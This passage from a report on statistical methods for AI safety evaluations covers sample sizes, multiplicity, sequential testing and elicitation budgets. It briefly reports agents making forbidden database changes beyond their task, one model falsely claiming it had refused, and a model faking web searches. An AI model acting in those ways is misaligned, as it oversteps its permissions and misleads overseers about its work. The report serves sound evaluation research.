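The starting odds are a matter of judgement, and a company will probably choose more favourable ones than its critics would. Evaluators can avoid some of that disagreement by publishing the two chances of passing, which readers can apply to their own starting odds.

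### Repeated attempts at the same task

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. Suppose evaluators have 20 networks and let an agent attack each one five times. The agent will probably succeed several times on a network where it knows a trick that works, and fail all five times on one that requires a skill it lacks.

Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if the results of one attempt on a network reveal nothing about the next, and 1 if the agent always gets the same result on a given network. In the notation used earlier for the variance between and within questions, ρ = *B*/(*B* + *W*). To correct for it when there are *m* attempts per network, evaluators can divide the total number of attempts by the *design effect*:

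1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With five attempts per network and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 attempts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. If all 100 fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 9%, not the 3% that evaluators would get by treating the attempts as independent. The corrected limit is approximate, and Kaur recommends calculating the final interval with a beta-binomial model, which allows the success rate to vary from task to task.

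Repeated attacks on the same network soon add little information. If the correlation between attempts on the same network is 0.5, 20 networks can never provide more information than 40 independent attempts, however often the agent attacks them. Attacking 100 different networks once each would provide as much information as 100 independent attempts. This limit applies only to claims about what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy, not to claims about these 20 networks alone.

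*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often AI agents damaged company databases and found that the correlation was about 0.21 in one set of results and 0.12 in another. It also cites a correlation of 0.48 from a different benchmark, which graded performance on a scale instead of recording damage as yes or no. With five attempts per task, 100 attempts would be worth about 54, 67 and 34 independent ones, respectively. These values differ enough that evaluators should estimate the correlation for their own tasks, for instance in a small pilot.

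Different tasks can also be too similar. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and their scores are highly correlated. Passing several of them may therefore provide less evidence than it appears to. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) suggest organising tests into scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples of each instance, so that evaluators can tell an agent's inconsistency from differences between tasks.

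Readers can make these corrections only if developers report the right numbers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that would produce such a response in five tries. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't tell how often a user who asks once would get a harmful response.

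### What hierarchical models add

When an evaluator has only a few attempts at each of many tasks, analysing the tasks separately gives very noisy estimates, while pooling them hides the differences between tasks. HiBayES, a method and software package that Luettgau and colleagues developed at AISI, uses a compromise called *partial pooling*.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts across many networks, but on 2 of 4 attempts at one particular network. Its rate on that network is probably above 10%, but four attempts are weak evidence that it is really 50%. If the analyst gives the overall average as much weight as ten attempts, the estimate is

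(10 × 10% + 2) / (10 + 4) = 21%

With 20 successes in 40 attempts, the same formula gives 42%, because there is now much more evidence about that network. A *hierarchical model* estimates from the data how much weight the average should get. HiBayES can do this at several levels at once, such as repeated attempts, questions, subjects and AI models, and estimates the uncertainty at each.

Luettgau and colleagues claim that this method gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Conventional t-tests, which compare averages, usually need 20 to 30 in each group. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the work, describes three applications. One compared two language models across several subjects, and the method found differences similar to those from t-tests but described the uncertainty more fully. In another, the method handled a benchmark for agents in which models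 always solved some tasks and never solved others.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical Bayesian models with three other methods. Two of them ignored the grouping of the data and gave biased estimates, which can make AI models seem to differ when they don't. The third, a *cluster bootstrap*, accounted for the grouping by resampling whole groups of results to estimate uncertainty. However, its estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as those of the hierarchical models.

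Partial pooling may understate the danger when an agent is dangerous on one network and harmless on the rest, because it pulls the dangerous result down towards the average. With many attempts per network, the model will estimate a large variation between networks and pull the result down less. One or two attempts may be too few to reveal that variation, so a claim about the worst case still requires repeated attempts at each network.

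### When Bayesian methods suit small samples

Luettgau and colleagues criticise comparing a single score with a threshold. If the threshold is 25%, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% should cause about equal concern. Bayesian methods let evaluators report the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, which is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know.

To get that probability, they need a prior. Suppose they consider every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and an agent then fails 20 attempts. Because this prior is so vague, the Bayesian upper limit is about 13%, only slightly below the 14% from the standard method. There is an 89% probability that the rate is below 10%.

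A more informative prior can let evaluators reach a conclusion from a much smaller sample, but it can also determine the result in advance. Suppose the company's previous agent succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts, and evaluators count those attempts as the new agent's. They clear the new agent if there is at least a 95% probability that its success rate is below 10%. The new agent could then succeed in 4 of its own 20 attempts and still pass. An agent with a true rate of exactly 10% would pass about 96% of the time, even though the evaluators appear to be using a 95% standard.

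Older models can be very poor guides to newer ones, as the results on Zero Energy showed. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes Bayesian intervals for repeated attempts and supports reusing earlier evidence only "when justified". E9 sets a similar condition for Bayesian methods in general.

Bayesian methods are therefore most useful when evaluators have related results from the same model, such as a few attempts at each of many similar tasks. If evaluators borrow results from an earlier model, they should repeat the analysis with a prior that assumes the new model may be much more capable. They should also calculate how often their rule would clear a model exactly at the threshold.

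Evaluators don't have to settle the general dispute between frequentists and Bayesians first. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes a frequentist approach to small AI evaluations, although one of the intervals it recommends supports the Bayesian case. It considers failing to estimate uncertainty at all a much greater risk than choosing the wrong method.

### Clean results that prove little

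In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat testing for the absence of a capability as a one-sided test like the one above. They derive exact tests, power curves, and methods for checking results early and for testing several capabilities. Applying these to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, a developer whose policy implies a 1% threshold needs at least 299 failures in a row, since 50 would leave an upper limit of about 6% on the model's success rate.

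Kaur's analysis of red-team results covers eight widely used test sets. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% if the model gives no harmful responses. None is large enough to rule out 0.1%, since the largest has 2,100 items. (Two of the eight don't measure harmful responses directly, so the comparison only concerns their size.)

AdvBench, one of the best-known safety benchmarks, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model responds harmlessly to all of them, and a reader wants to know whether its true harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would produce this result about 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate about 77%. If the reader thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50% to 44%. A single harmful response would have raised it to 61%.

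This test is hard because the two rates are close together. The same 520 responses are enough to rule out a harm rate above 0.57%. They would also be much better at distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5%, reducing the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five harmful responses, so seeing none is strong evidence against that rate.

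A company that wants to show its new model is safer than the old one needs even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, it must test each model on about 3,700 prompts. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

For rare harms, using a better test may take fewer resources than running a larger one. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Getting equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts. But the 90% and 10% are illustrative, and evaluators would have to measure the real figures on models known to be dangerous or safe. They also have to count a specialist's hundred prompts, each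 based on the last response, as one campaign rather than a hundred independent tests.

Khurdi's study shows that a single run can easily miss a problem. Nine AI models worked on 20 tasks in simulated business databases, and Khurdi's software compared each database before and after a run to find harmful changes outside the task. Across 2,128 runs, no model caused damage every time it attempted a task. In a development set of 13 model-task pairs that sometimes caused damage, a single run would show no damage 80% of the time on average.

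The result was weaker, at 57.5%, in a separate group of models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation. Khurdi reports this result as underpowered because it was based on only five combinations and the preregistered minimum was eight. Five combinations are also too few to establish that tasks never fail every time. By the rule for zero successes, up to 45% of damaging combinations could still fail every time.

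Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs on a task that required approval before a change, a rate of about 16%. At that rate, an auditor would need 18 runs to have less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. But the rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 33%, and at the lower end the auditor would need about 55 runs.

The 80% figure shows that one clean run is a poor basis for certifying an agent that can alter important records. It doesn't measure how often a single run would miss damage in a company's ordinary work, because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would occur in some runs and not others.

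### Errors that a larger sample does not correct

A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for a difference between the test and the real world. One of the largest checks of how much that difference matters is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next response, and used the results to predict how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release.

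Researchers preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's conversations. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 conversations with no cases, far more than most dangerous-capability evaluations could collect. The researchers found no new kind, but some of their predictions for known kinds were badly wrong.

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If their estimate had come from two cases in 100,000 conversations, the 95% upper limit would have been about 6, still far below the actual rate.

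They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Rare failures would still be easy to miss, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

A larger sample also does not correct mistakes in scoring. In 12 of 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 made the forbidden change and then wrote that it had refused. A grader who read only its messages would have counted those runs as safe.

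The tasks may be unrepresentative. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This is a good reason not to use these benchmarks to predict harm in ordinary use, but a weaker reason not to use them to study misuse, because most chatbot users aren't attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

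Weak elicitation may be the most serious of these errors for a rule-out claim. Suppose an agent given a basic prompt never breaks into a network, but succeeds 20% of the time with better tools. Evaluators who give it those tools have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success within 14 attempts. With the basic prompt, they could run 2,995 attempts, see no successes, and report an upper limit of 0.1% on the agent's success rate.

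## Testing several capabilities and looking at results more than once

A plan that clears a model if it succeeds in at most three of 76 attempts limits the chance of a false clearance for one capability tested once. But developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and they may retest the same one after a disappointing result or another round of training. Each extra test adds another chance of error. Statisticians call the effect on the overall error rates *multiplicity*.

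In section 5.6 of E9, ICH prefers that sponsors reduce the number of comparisons before correcting for multiplicity. A sponsor can name one primary endpoint, choose the most important comparison between treatments, or replace a series of measurements with one summary. The sponsor must identify any remaining multiplicity in the protocol. In the analysis plan, the sponsor must either describe a correction or explain why the trial doesn't need one.

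AI evaluators can do the same. With three scoring rules and four budgets, they have twelve ways to calculate an agent's success rate at breaking into networks. If they choose one rule and one budget in advance, they have a single result and don't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

### Clearing a model on ten tests

Suppose a company tests a model for ten dangerous capabilities and limits the chance of a false clearance to 5% on each. If the model is exactly at the threshold for all ten, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false clearance is

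1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Whether the company needs a correction depends on what it does with the results. If it clears the model only when the model passes all ten tests, it doesn't need one. To be cleared, a model with a dangerous capability would have to pass the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other nine tests can only make a false clearance less likely, even if the results are correlated. ICH uses the same reasoning for a drug that must show an effect on each of several primary endpoints. The sponsor doesn't have to adjust the type I error, but should think carefully about the type II error and the sample size.

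The drawback for the AI company is many false alarms. Under the 76-attempt plan, a model with a true success rate of 2% has a 93% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten only about half the time. To raise that to 80%, the model needs about a 98% chance of passing each test. The company could achieve this by making 103 attempts per capability and allowing up to five successes, which takes 1,030 attempts in total instead of 760.

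Letting the model fail one of the ten tests would cost the company much less, but the guarantee would no longer hold. A model that is dangerous in one respect and safe in the other nine could fail the test for its dangerous capability and still pass overall. With 76 attempts per test, the company would clear such a model about 56% of the time.

Companies may also make a separate decision about each capability, for example by removing the cybersecurity safeguards if the model passes the cybersecurity test. The 40% figure does apply then, because any of the ten decisions could be wrong. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Evaluators would test each capability at 0.5%, so the model would have to fail 51 times in a row instead of 29. The extra testing seems worthwhile if a single false clearance could lead to a catastrophe.

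### The dispute over strict corrections

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once, Bonferroni's and Simes's, which is less strict. With ten tests, Simes's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the next smallest with 1%, and so on up to the largest with 5%. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the result shows that at least one capability is below its threshold, but not which one.

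An extension by Yosef Hochberg fills that gap. If the largest p-value is 5% or less, the model passes all ten tests. If not, evaluators set that capability aside and check whether the next largest is 2.5% or less, in which case the model passes the remaining nine, and so on. So a model that does well on everything pays no penalty, and a company whose model fails one test may still be able to make claims about the others. (The method can fail if the tests are negatively correlated.)

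Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, favor lenient corrections for multiple testing in studies of harmful uplift, because strict ones such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". Suppose 100 people attempt ten tasks with a model and another 100 attempt them without it, and the model raises the success rate on one task from 50% to 70%. The study has an 83% chance of detecting this increase without a correction, but only 53% with Bonferroni.

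The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because their tests start from opposite presumptions. Vaccaro and colleagues presume that the model gives no uplift and look for evidence against that, so a strict correction makes it harder to raise an alarm. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi require evidence that a capability is below a threshold, so a strict correction makes it harder to clear the model. Evaluators should therefore correct strictly when they make several separate safety claims, and leniently when they search for danger.

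Lenient corrections produce false alarms. With ten independent comparisons and no correction, a harmless model will show at least one significant difference about 40% of the time. A company that sees this often may start to ignore the warnings. It could instead repeat the comparison with new participants, since a difference due to chance will rarely appear twice.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with each effect's size and confidence interval. They also want studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. That limits the chance of missing such an uplift to 5%, the same limit the rule-out tests here place on false clearances.

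### Running a test again

A company whose model fails one test out of ten will be tempted to run that test again. If it makes three independent runs and keeps the most favourable result, a model exactly at the threshold has a chance of passing of

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The company should count all the runs together instead. Suppose an agent succeeds three times in its first 29 attempts, twice in the next 29 and never in the last 29. At a threshold of 10%, the agent would pass the test on the last run alone. But the three runs together give 5 successes in 87 attempts, with an upper limit of about 12%, so the agent fails the test.

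Evaluators can make a similar mistake within a single run by checking results as they come in and stopping when the results look good. Each of the four plans in the earlier table (29, 46, 61 and 76 attempts, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes allowed) keeps false clearances below 5% if evaluators choose it in advance. But suppose they check after 29 attempts, continue to 46 if the agent hasn't passed, and so on up to 76. An agent with a true success rate of 10% then has about a 10% chance of passing at some point, twice the intended limit.

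### Planned looks at the data

Drug companies have good reason to look at results early, because if a drug clearly saves lives, it would be wrong to keep giving half the patients a placebo. An *interim analysis* compares the treatment groups before the trial is complete. A *group sequential design* schedules interim analyses after set numbers of patients and uses stopping rules that keep the overall type I error within its limit.

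There are many such rules. In an ordinary two-sided trial with two equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive limit of 5%, Stuart Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 2.9% at both looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method requires about 0.5% at the first look and 4.8% at the second. Their method makes it hard to stop early, but keeps the threshold close to 5% if the trial runs to the end.

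Both methods assume a fixed schedule, but *alpha spending* is more flexible. In advance, the sponsor chooses a formula for how much of the 5% the trial may have used by each stage, from none at the start to all of it at the end. If an analysis takes place earlier or later than planned, the formula still gives the amount available.

For the AI agent, evaluators could check the results after 40 attempts and clear the agent if it has never succeeded. Otherwise they continue to 80 attempts and clear it if it has succeeded at most three times in total. An agent with a true rate of 10% has about a 1.5% chance of passing at the first check and 2.9% at the second, or 4.4% overall. An agent with a true rate of 2% passes 93% of the time, the same as under the 76-attempt plan, but testing it takes an average of 62 attempts.

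Evaluators can stop testing and decline to clear the agent at any time, since this can't cause a false clearance. If the agent has already succeeded four times, there is no point in continuing. Similarly, ICH notes that drug sponsors generally need stronger evidence to stop a trial because the drug works than because it seems unsafe.

### The draft guideline on adaptive designs

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft ICH guideline on trials whose design can change in response to interim results. A sponsor might stop early, enrol more patients or drop one of two doses, if the protocol allows for the change before the trial starts. According to the draft, the type I error rate can more than double if a sponsor adjusts the sample size based on the effect observed so far and then analyses the data in the usual way.

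The draft also covers problems that a correct error rate doesn't solve. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the drug's effect because they stop when the results are extreme. The same thing happens in the two-look plan for the AI agent. An agent with a true success rate of 2% will pass at the first look about 45% of the time, and evaluators will then report a success rate of zero. A short trial also reveals less about side effects and particular groups of patients, just as a short evaluation reveals less about which networks the agent can break into.

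The draft recommends *non-binding* rules for stopping a trial that seems unlikely to succeed, which the sponsor can override without raising the type I error. Some sponsors prefer binding rules, which let them relax the standard for success slightly. If such a sponsor then continues a trial that should have stopped, the type I error rate is no longer controlled.

Interim results can also influence behaviour. Doctors who hear that a drug is doing badly may enrol fewer patients, so the draft recommends that independent people review the unblinded data. Similarly, testers in an AI evaluation who see that an agent is close to passing might put less effort into improving its prompt.

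Drug companies object to having to justify adaptive designs so thoroughly. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency received 22 comments on the draft. One industry federation argued that sponsors are always uncertain when they plan a trial and use adaptive designs to deal with this, "not to cut corners". The burden of justification would be lighter for AI evaluators. The draft warns that adaptive designs work poorly when patients enrol much faster than their outcomes become known, but an AI agent's result may be available within hours.

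ICH endorsed the draft of E20 for consultation in June 2025, and FDA published it that September with the label "Not for implementation". ICH did not adopt E20 in June 2026, when the only final text was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic. E20's status may have changed since then.

### Checking after every attempt

Evaluators can also check the results after every attempt, using the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They calculate how much more likely the results so far would be if the agent were safe than if it were dangerous. With a safe rate of 2% and a dangerous rate of 10%, the ratio after *s* successes and *f* failures is

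(0.02/0.10)ˢ × (0.98/0.90)ᶠ

Each failure raises the ratio by about 9%, and each success divides it by five. Evaluators clear the agent if the ratio reaches 20 and stop without clearing it if the ratio falls to 1/10. They clear an agent that never succeeds after 36 attempts. One success delays this to attempt 56, and two delay it to attempt 75. If the agent succeeds twice in its first 12 attempts, they stop without clearing it.

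The limit of 20 keeps false clearances to at most 5% because every sequence of results that clears the agent is at least 20 times as likely with a 2% success rate as with a 10% rate. The probabilities of all those sequences add up to at most 1 under the 2% rate, so they add up to at most 1/20 under the 10% rate.

| Plan | False clearance (true rate 10%) | Power (true rate 2%) | Average attempts (true rate 2%) | Maximum attempts |
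|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look after 76 attempts | 4.7% | 93% | 76 | 76 |
| Looks after 40 and 80 attempts | 4.4% | 93% | 62 | 80 |
| Look after every attempt | 4.5% | 94% | 53 | None |

In this example, checking after every attempt saves about 30% of the attempts on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. An agent with a true rate of 10% needs only about 31 attempts on average, because the test usually ends early with a failure.

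The saving isn't guaranteed in any single test, because an agent with a 2% rate will need more than 75 attempts about 11% of the time. Evaluators can cap the number of attempts without increasing false clearances if they treat an unfinished test as a failure. The method may save money but not time, since a company with enough computers could run all 76 attempts at once.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same. If the first 36 attempts are all on networks that the agent finds hard, it will pass before it reaches the ones it can break into. Evaluators should therefore put the networks in random order.

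### Testing successive checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model from partway through its training. A company might test several checkpoints to get early warning of a dangerous capability. If it intends to release only the last one and tests that one in full, the earlier tests don't make a false clearance any more likely. But if it tests ten checkpoints that are all exactly at the threshold and releases whichever one passes, the chance of a false clearance is again 40%.

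The company may also let its staff use each checkpoint that passes. Each clearance is then a separate decision, and the company may not know in advance how many there will be. One solution is to halve the allowed error rate each time, from 2.5% for the first checkpoint to 1.25% for the second and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, however long training continues. If evaluators allow no successes, the first checkpoint needs 36 failures in a row to pass, and the tenth needs 95.

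Reusing results from an earlier checkpoint is as risky as reusing them from an earlier model, so evaluators should restart the count for each new checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint fails 30 times in a row, and further training then raises its success rate to 20%. If evaluators add the new attempts to the old ones, the new checkpoint only has to fail six more times in a row to pass, and the chance of that is about 26%. Evaluators should also restart the count after giving the agent better tools or a better prompt.

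Starting the test again takes few attempts when a checkpoint has become much more capable. If evaluators check the results after every attempt, a checkpoint with a 30% success rate will fail the test within 12 attempts about nine times out of ten.

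## Deciding how hard to try to bring out a capability

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), no model finished it until evaluators let it use at least 30 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have seen nothing but failures, however many attempts they ran. In tests described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best models finished the same range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

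*Elicitation* is the work of prompting, equipping or training a model so that a test shows what it can do. A success rate holds only for the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that the evaluators used. As *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, evaluators can't tell from the rate alone whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

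Weak elicitation can easily cause a larger error than chance does. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose evaluators use the earlier plan of about 180 attempts with up to 11 successes allowed, which rules out a 10% success rate. The model would have about an 80% chance of passing with the smaller budget and almost no chance with the larger one. Over 180 attempts, chance would usually move the 5% figure by no more than about 3 points, while the larger budget would raise it by 25.

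AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that saves money by testing only until each result is precise enough, but better statistics can't make up for a bad prompt.

### How elicitation differs from dose

ICH asks that heart-rhythm studies test drugs at exposures well above those expected in normal treatment. Evaluators can likewise give an agent more tokens, attempts and tools than most attackers would.

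A drug company can estimate the highest exposure a patient is likely to reach, because the label limits the dose and investigators can measure how fast the body removes the drug, but nobody can estimate the most effort an attacker will ever make. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an attacker who could afford 10 million tokens per attempt can afford 100 million, even though the model hasn't changed. Someone may also write better software for running the model.

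Elicitation also has many parts, whereas dose is a single number, and more elicitation doesn't always improve performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) cites studies in which longer runs made models do worse. Evaluators therefore can't find a model's limit just by increasing every part of elicitation.

### Tuning on some tasks and reporting on others

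AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist for its own researchers. They establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot. They then fix egregious failures, give the model suitable tools, work through the prompting techniques that might help, and report both the ideas that worked and those that failed. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. It treats the more creative parts of the work as evolving norms, which seems right, since nobody can specify in advance which prompt will work.

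In July 2026, a group of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, published a version for outside evaluators. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* divides the test items into three sets, with no item in more than one:

| Set | Share of items | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | About 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves |
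| Tuning | 70–80% | Improving prompts, settings and other choices |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | The reported result, after tuning has finished |

Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning. The network calls failing to keep tuning and evaluation data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 20 tasks, and the agent's true success rate is 10% with every prompt. If the results are independent, there is about a 59% chance that at least one prompt will score 25% or more by luck. On new tasks, that prompt would score about 10%. Evaluators who reported the best score would be *overfitting*, which means adapting to the peculiarities of one set of tasks. *The Capability Frontier* corrects for the same bias when it takes the best of several noisy runs.

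In that example, overfitting makes the agent look more dangerous than it is, but it can also make an agent look less dangerous than it is. A prompt full of hints for the tuning tasks may work worse on new tasks than a plain prompt, so the score on the evaluation set comes out too low. METR (2024), in an example set of elicitation guidelines, suggests that evaluators who suspect overfitting also test an agent that is less closely fitted to the tuning tasks.

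Holding tasks back leaves a small sample for the final claim. A company with 100 tasks might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final result. If the agent fails all 24, the upper limit on its success rate is about 12%, which is too high to rule out a 10% success rate. Failing all 100 would give a limit of 3%. Ruling out 10% takes at least 29 final tasks with one attempt each, or 97 to 145 tasks in total if 20% to 30% are held back for the final result. Ruling out 1% takes about 1,000 to 1,500 in total.

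Repeating the 24 tasks helps a little. With five attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the 120 attempts are equivalent to 40 independent ones. If all 120 failed, the upper limit would fall to about 7%.

The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. For a rule-out claim, evaluators would do better to calculate how many evaluation items the claim requires, set those aside, and tune on the rest. That won't work for a cyber range, which is a single computer network and can't be divided. Evaluators could instead tune their agent on easier ranges and keep the hardest for the final test. The network's document doesn't formally cover tests of agents, although the network says many of the practices in it apply to them.

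An attacker doesn't have to set tasks aside for a final test, and can keep adjusting the agent on the network it is attacking. METR partly allows for this by sorting failures according to how easily someone could fix them. If an agent refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions, the evaluators should fix the problem even during the final test, or count the run as a success. If the agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea, they should try to improve it on the tuning tasks but count any remaining failures as failures. Evaluators can take either approach with failures that fall in between, where a fix for one task might cause trouble on another, such as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

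The network also wants evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, and to include the settings they discarded. Readers can use this log to judge whether the team stopped too early. The team probably did if the last five changes each raised the score by 3 points, but a low final score is more convincing if the last thirty had no effect.

### What larger budgets revealed

AISI reported in March 2026 that it and the security company Irregular had given models much larger token budgets than usual on their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates increased by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

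If the model in AISI's example followed that pattern between 5% and 30%, it would gain a little over 5 percentage points per doubling and cross a 10% threshold at just under 4 million tokens. An evaluator could therefore clear the model with a limit of 2 million tokens but not with a limit of 5 million.

AISI cautioned that it had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. But an attempt at the larger budget cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60. At the average price, 299 attempts would cost about $3,000, and if they all failed, they would be enough to rule out a 1% success rate.

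McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, then compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran each task five times, let the models summarise earlier work when their context windows filled up, and allowed repeated submissions. On 71 cyber tasks, they used data from ten models, ranging from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

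Their definition of "still improving" is easy to meet, however. They counted a curve as nearly flat only if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the second half of the budget. Each model made 355 attempts at the cyber tasks, so two successes that came only in the second half would count as improvement.

The gains on the other benchmarks varied widely. The table shows the average gain compared with the usual budget in published tests, or with the top of the usual range.

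| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
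| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they didn't. Some of the gain from feedback may just be guessing, since a person who finds the right answer after being told "wrong" many times hasn't shown much knowledge. Such feedback is realistic in a network attack, where the attacker can see whether the break-in worked, but someone planning work with a pathogen may wait weeks for a result that is hard to interpret. AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, so evidence from cyber tasks may not carry over to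 biology.

AISI's July article also estimated time horizons, as METR does, but for an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the best models on its cyber tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite in May took a human 12 hours, according to AISI. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget.

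A token limit that was high enough for last year's models can therefore be too low for this year's. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most worrying.

### How much effort is enough

The simplest norm is a fixed budget. UK AISI and CAISI used one for Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Such a comparison is easy to understand and repeat. But nobody has shown that attackers stop at 100 million tokens, and the same limit may suit one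 model better than another. AISI acknowledged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier test of two other Chinese models, that it had not tailored its elicitation to them and had probably slightly underestimated them.

A fixed number of tokens also represents very different amounts of effort, because prices vary between models. AISI estimated that an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $10,000, an attacker could make 117 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 or about 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress per attempt.

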